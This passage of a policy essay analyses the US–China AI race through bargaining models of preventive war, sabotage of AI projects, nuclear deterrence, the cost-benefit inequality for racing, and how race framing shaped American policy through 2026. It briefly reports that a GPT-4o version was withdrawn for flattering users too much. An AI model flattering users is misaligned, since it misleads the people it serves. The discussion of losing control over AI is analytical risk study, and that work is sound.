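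Changes within each country are more informative than a comparison of the two. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled Xinjiang for more than sixty years before it built the surveillance platform there, after a series of attacks and the arrival of a new regional party secretary in 2016. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions in July 2025, then tried to ruin the company over them seven months later. Neither country's war record or form of government changed enough in those periods to explain these shifts. The leaders' choices explain more, although the Chinese system let its leaders go much further.

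American law gives citizens the most protection, immigrants less, and foreigners abroad almost none. A Chinese citizen has good reason to prefer the American system of domestic government, but an Iranian or a Venezuelan can infer much less from that system about how the United States would use stronger AI against their country.

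## What the evidence means for the case for racing

A state that is falling behind in an AI race may have a reason to start a war before anyone has won, even if it has no aggressive disposition. People who argue about the race mostly ask what the winner would do with its lead.

### Why a peaceful state might attack first

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize, such as influence over a region, in each of two equal periods. The prize is worth 1 each time, and both states care about the future as much as the present. A war today settles who gets the prize in both periods. The rising state would win that war with probability p, but if the states wait, its chance of winning would rise to p + d. War lowers the declining state's total payoff by c.

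If the declining state fights now, it can expect 2(1 − p) − c. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will be stronger and will offer only what the declining state could then expect from fighting, which is 1 − p − d − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − p − d − c), so the declining state fights if d is greater than p.

Suppose p is 0.2 and c is 0.1. If d is 0.5, fighting is worth 1.5 and peace is worth only 1.2, so the declining state attacks. If d is 0.1, peace is worth 1.6, which is more than fighting, so the state does not attack.

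When d is 0.5, both states would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state everything today and 0.55 tomorrow. The declining state would get 1.55, compared with 1.5 from war, and the rising state would get 0.45, compared with at most 0.4. But tomorrow the rising state could make its rival accept 0.2, so the declining state would not believe a promise of 0.55. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can arise even when neither state is greedy or mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits Robert Powell with the standard example, in which bargaining fails although both states have complete information. In Gartzke's account, by contrast, governments fight because they are unsure of each other's strength or resolve.

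The cost of war drops out of the rule because the declining state bears it either way, by fighting today or by accepting a worse offer tomorrow. This holds only while the cost is small, because a state can always give up tomorrow's prize without fighting and so never has to accept less than 0. The table keeps p at 0.2.

| Shift in power (d) | Cost of war (c) | Fighting now | Best peace | Result |
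|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.8 (rival certain to win later) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 5 (nuclear war) | −3.4 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the model, a state that expects to lose everything tomorrow still won't fight today if war would destroy more than the prize is worth. But the model probably understates the danger of war, because it lets the rising state hand over the whole prize today, which no real government would do.

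Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, built a more detailed model in which a shift in the likely outcome of a war gives neither side a reason to fight, because the two can adjust their bargain as power changes. War comes from differences in how the two sides judge the changing risks of war. It becomes more likely as its expected harm falls, and a rising state is generally more willing to fight the more it accepts risk and the less it likes the status quo. Unlike Organski, they give no special importance to the point where two states become equal in power. A shift that takes the rising state to 70 percent of its rival's power should have the same effect on its demands as one that takes it to 100 or 130 percent.

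They also argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Great wars begin as small ones that other powers join, as when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914. The planners of a preventive attack over AI might likewise start out thinking they could contain it.

### Preventive war and sabotage over AI

If the United States were close to a decisive strategic advantage, China would be the declining state. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that a great power in that position would sabotage its rival's project. It could use cyberattacks or even bomb data centers. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it the safest realistic way to keep either country from rushing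 ahead alone.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks a forecast into three steps and collects the objections to each. The estimates for the second and third steps assume that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | China's nuclear weapons would still protect it |
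| China delays the American project by at least six months | 60% | China would fear escalation, or expect to copy American advances quickly |
| The United States gives way rather than risk a world war | 60% | It might move its AI underground, or think China was bluffing |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent, but the result is sensitive to small changes in judgment. It would be 15 percent if each estimate were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

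Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity. China could hack training runs, hire criminals to cut a data center's cables, assassinate researchers, fire conventional missiles, or explode a nuclear weapon high above the country to destroy its electronics. He thinks the milder attacks are far more likely. They also fit the bargaining model less well, because they demand little of the attacker but don't settle the dispute. A state that delayed its rival by six months would face the same decision again when that time was up.

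It would also be hard to say when China should act. AI projects grow gradually, so there may be no event as clear as a missile launch to trigger a response. Delaney answers that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that either government would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence will probably treat it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm a government just as much. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes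 a large share of the world's advanced chips.

#### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. He includes superintelligence under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as a person. To disarm such a rival, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads. This would take thousands of steps with uncertain results, and the attacker could never rehearse them together. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide small nuclear devices in the attacker's cities.

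North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of destruction. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a state with much better AI would still have to accept more of that risk than its rival to win.

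Fearon expects the bargaining model's c to remain enormous. If he is right, the loser of an AI race has little reason to start a preventive war, and the winner gains much less than Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect. But this applies mainly to nuclear powers. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, so the Philippines or Venezuela would have more to fear from the winner than China or the United States would.

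However, leaders act on what they believe, and they may not believe Fearon. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI actually is. In the bargaining model, a state might attack even if it thinks a large shift in power is unlikely. Suppose again that p is 0.2 and c is 0.1, and that the balance of power will either stay the same or shift so far that the rising state wins everything. The declining state attacks if it thinks the chance of that shift is more than about 29 percent, even if a better-informed observer would put the chance at zero.

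That result depends on leaders expecting to lose little by attacking, and they often underestimate how much they will lose in a war. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, warns that aggressors often expect new technology to bring a quick victory. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914, and in 1941 it sent troops into Russia without winter coats. American officials expected precision weapons to make Iraq easy in 2003. He worries that AI will similarly lead aggressors to hope they can cripple an enemy's leadership in one blow. Most of the wars O'Hanlon chose went badly, and the 1991 Gulf War was quick. But a leader deciding whether to attack can't know whether the war will be quick, and AI that speeds up planning and targeting could make a short war look more likely than it is.

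Mueller also considers the possibility that China would not want to stop the United States. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

#### How the war record affects a rival's fear

The United States could try to make an attack less tempting by promising never to use AI to destroy another government. Patell and Guest examine how it might make that promise believable and identify two obstacles. A country may act differently once it has far more power, and its aims may change with its leaders. Both obstacles also weaken forecasts based on past wars. A future president might not feel bound by the promise, and American voters might not punish anyone for breaking it if it was made to China.

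Delaney suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI systems by requiring them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any system without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

Patell and Guest note that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. The war record therefore matters here because Chinese leaders must judge whether the United States would leave them in power, not whether it is more aggressive than China, as in Wright's comparison. Delaney lists America's past attempts at regime change among the reasons they would not trust the United States, and the seizure of Maduro and the killing of Khamenei in 2026 can only have strengthened that distrust. If China were ahead, its threats against Taiwan would likewise make its reassurances harder for Washington to believe,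 though Americans would have fewer examples of China removing distant governments.

The promise would not have to be perfect. China is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and what the United States would do with it. In the example above, lowering the declining state's estimate of the chance of total defeat from 35 to 25 percent would be enough to prevent the attack.

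### The choice to race as an inequality

Advocates of racing and of restraint often talk past each other because they are discussing different parts of the same comparison. Racing makes sense if:

gain in the chance of leading × difference in value between the winners > added risk of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe

The catastrophe could be a loss of human control over AI or a war that the race provokes. Suppose that racing raises the chance of an American lead by 20 percentage points, that an American lead would be 10 units better for the world than a Chinese one, and that a catastrophe would destroy 100 units. The left side is then 0.2 × 10, or 2 units. Racing would do more expected harm than good if it raised the risk of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, for example from 10 to just over 12 percent.

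These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the answer depends on each judgment. The table keeps the loss at 100 and gives the largest added risk at which racing could still be justified.

| Difference between the winners | If racing raises the chance of leading by 20 points | If it raises the chance by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| 10 | 2 points | 0.5 points |
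| 50 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 90 | 18 points | 4.5 points |

The war record is mainly relevant to the difference between the winners, and only to part of it. Suppose 3 of the 10 units come from a belief that China would be more likely to conquer other countries, and the other 7 from fears of permanent repression and surveillance exports. A reader persuaded by Wright that the two states were equally likely to conquer would reduce the difference to 7, and the largest acceptable added risk would fall from 2 points to 1.4. A reader who drew the opposite lesson and doubled the 3 units to 6 would raise it to 2.6 points. People disagree by much more than that about how dangerous racing is.

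Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction could reach a very different answer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If racing raises the preferred side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, accepting 10 points of catastrophic risk makes sense only if the difference in value between the two sides' victories is at least half as large as the loss from catastrophe. A belief that strong has to rest on how the CCP governs, because nothing in China's record of foreign wars could support it.

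A formal model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adds the rival's choice. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth less, and an uncontrolled superintelligence harms both. The result depends mainly on the size of that harm and on how far ahead the leader is:

- If both states fear losing control enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
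- If both fear the other's victory more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both may prefer to pause but only if each trusts the other to do the same.
- A leader may also pause while a state that is behind races to overtake it.

In their model, pausing becomes more attractive as states take the danger more seriously, and moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes a pause more likely because neither state can be confident of winning.

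Their model assumes that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a pause carries none. On the numbers above, an added risk of 15 points would justify racing only if the difference between the winners exceeded 75. But the 15 percent comes from surveys about the dangers of AI in general, which did not measure how much of the danger racing would add. A pause could also end badly if a less careful group kept developing AI in secret. For both reasons, the direction of their result is more useful than the figure.

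### What racing adds to the risk

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect the added risk to be substantial. Developers in a race have less time to make sure an AI pursues the goals they intend. They also become more secretive, so outsiders notice fewer mistakes and rivals find it harder to cooperate on safety research. If several groups disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious group decides for everyone by going first.

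Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, offers some evidence in his chapter of the RAND volume. In 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o after release because it flattered users too much. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

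This evidence is about competition among three companies that are all American or American-owned. An agreement with China would not by itself stop OpenAI from hurrying to beat Anthropic. Domestic regulation could, but fear of China is one of the main arguments against it.

Racing may also bring less benefit than its advocates expect. According to Brundage, RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against skilled government hackers. If China can steal a model soon after an American company builds it, moving faster increases the danger without extending the American lead much. China may also respond by speeding up. In that case, the right-hand column of the table applies, and the two countries' relative positions could stay almost unchanged.

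#### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner replies that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend some months on safety, which a country with a rival close behind could not do without risking its lead. If that is right, racing now could reduce the total risk, which would make the right side of the inequality negative. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports him, because in it a leader that is far ahead can find it rational to pause.

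But the argument works only if the leading country is willing to use up its lead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumes an American government that cares about safety and a China that does not attack first. A leading country can also always justify keeping its whole lead, because it never knows exactly how close its rival is.

Sarah Kreps makes a less familiar case for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. Shortening that period would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake, and AGI could later help leaders predict how an adversary would read their actions. Her argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, but a race gives each side a reason to hide it. Her case therefore supports fast, open development more than it supports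 the contest Aschenbrenner describes.

#### The objection to stopping alone

Many people who accept all these dangers still oppose an American pause because they think China would carry on. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which concluded that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to spend more than $53 billion working toward superintelligence.

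This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to seeking an agreement. Brundage thinks governments could check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips and the large data centers that use them. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so an agreement based on chips would only delay it. They place more hope in joint safety research, which would help whoever finished first.

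A country can also stay ahead by slowing its rival. Amodei's case for an American lead relies heavily on denying China advanced chips, which widens the gap without requiring American companies to test their models less. But under the bargaining model, export controls increase the shift in power that China expects, which gives it a stronger reason to act before the shift is complete.

Fearon writes that if AI could give a government godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with them. This is hard for advocates of a democratic lead to answer, because the more decisive they say the advantage will be, the more their case depends on democratic institutions withstanding it.

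### How far China is racing

The gain from racing also depends on what China is doing. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a spring 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, finds little sign that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. The government's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project.

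Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Transformer argues that they invest a fraction of what their Western rivals do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap looks smaller using Alibaba's $53 billion plan, a better comparison for the largest American companies, but Transformer reports that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

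Rendall and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add that neither country keeps its AI work as secret as the nuclear powers kept their nuclear work. They note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips, which a government determined to win whatever the consequences would not do. But both accounts rely on the work of the same researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

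China may be spending less because it doesn't want to race or because it lacks the means, and the same ambiguity weakens the argument from its war record. Kwan Yee Ng, of the consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits a country with fewer advanced chips and plenty of industrial data. China might behave differently if it had unlimited chips.

If China does not want to race, the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and an American sprint could push China into racing. If China wants to race but lacks chips, speeding up American research would still add little, because the shortage is already holding China back.

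### How race framing has shaped American policy

American fears of losing an AI race grew after July 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how companies then used those fears. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI and won large contracts from it. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

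Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that he was using the story as a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Within months he co-wrote the paper warning that a race could end in sabotage.

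The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the supposed arms race as a vital asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

It is harder to show that the framing caused particular policies. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons concerned its design. The framing also does not determine policy by itself, since the two most recent presidents have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the same fear. President Biden restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because some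 of his officials thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. President Trump's advisers have argued that America wins if the world, including China, runs on American technology.

The race framing has probably had more effect on what governments refuse to consider. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues fear that China could come to feel it must race because Americans keep saying it already is.

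The clearest American example came in September 2026, when Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump, asked about the slowdown the next day, said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that critics were raising things "that won't happen".

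In terms of the inequality, Trump treated the added risk as zero, so any increase in the chance of leading would justify racing. His answer also counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a leading country would use part of its lead for safety. The United States had a lead, and the heads of its main AI companies were asking to use some of it. Trump refused on the grounds that the country must not fall behind China, an argument several of them had made to Washington for years.
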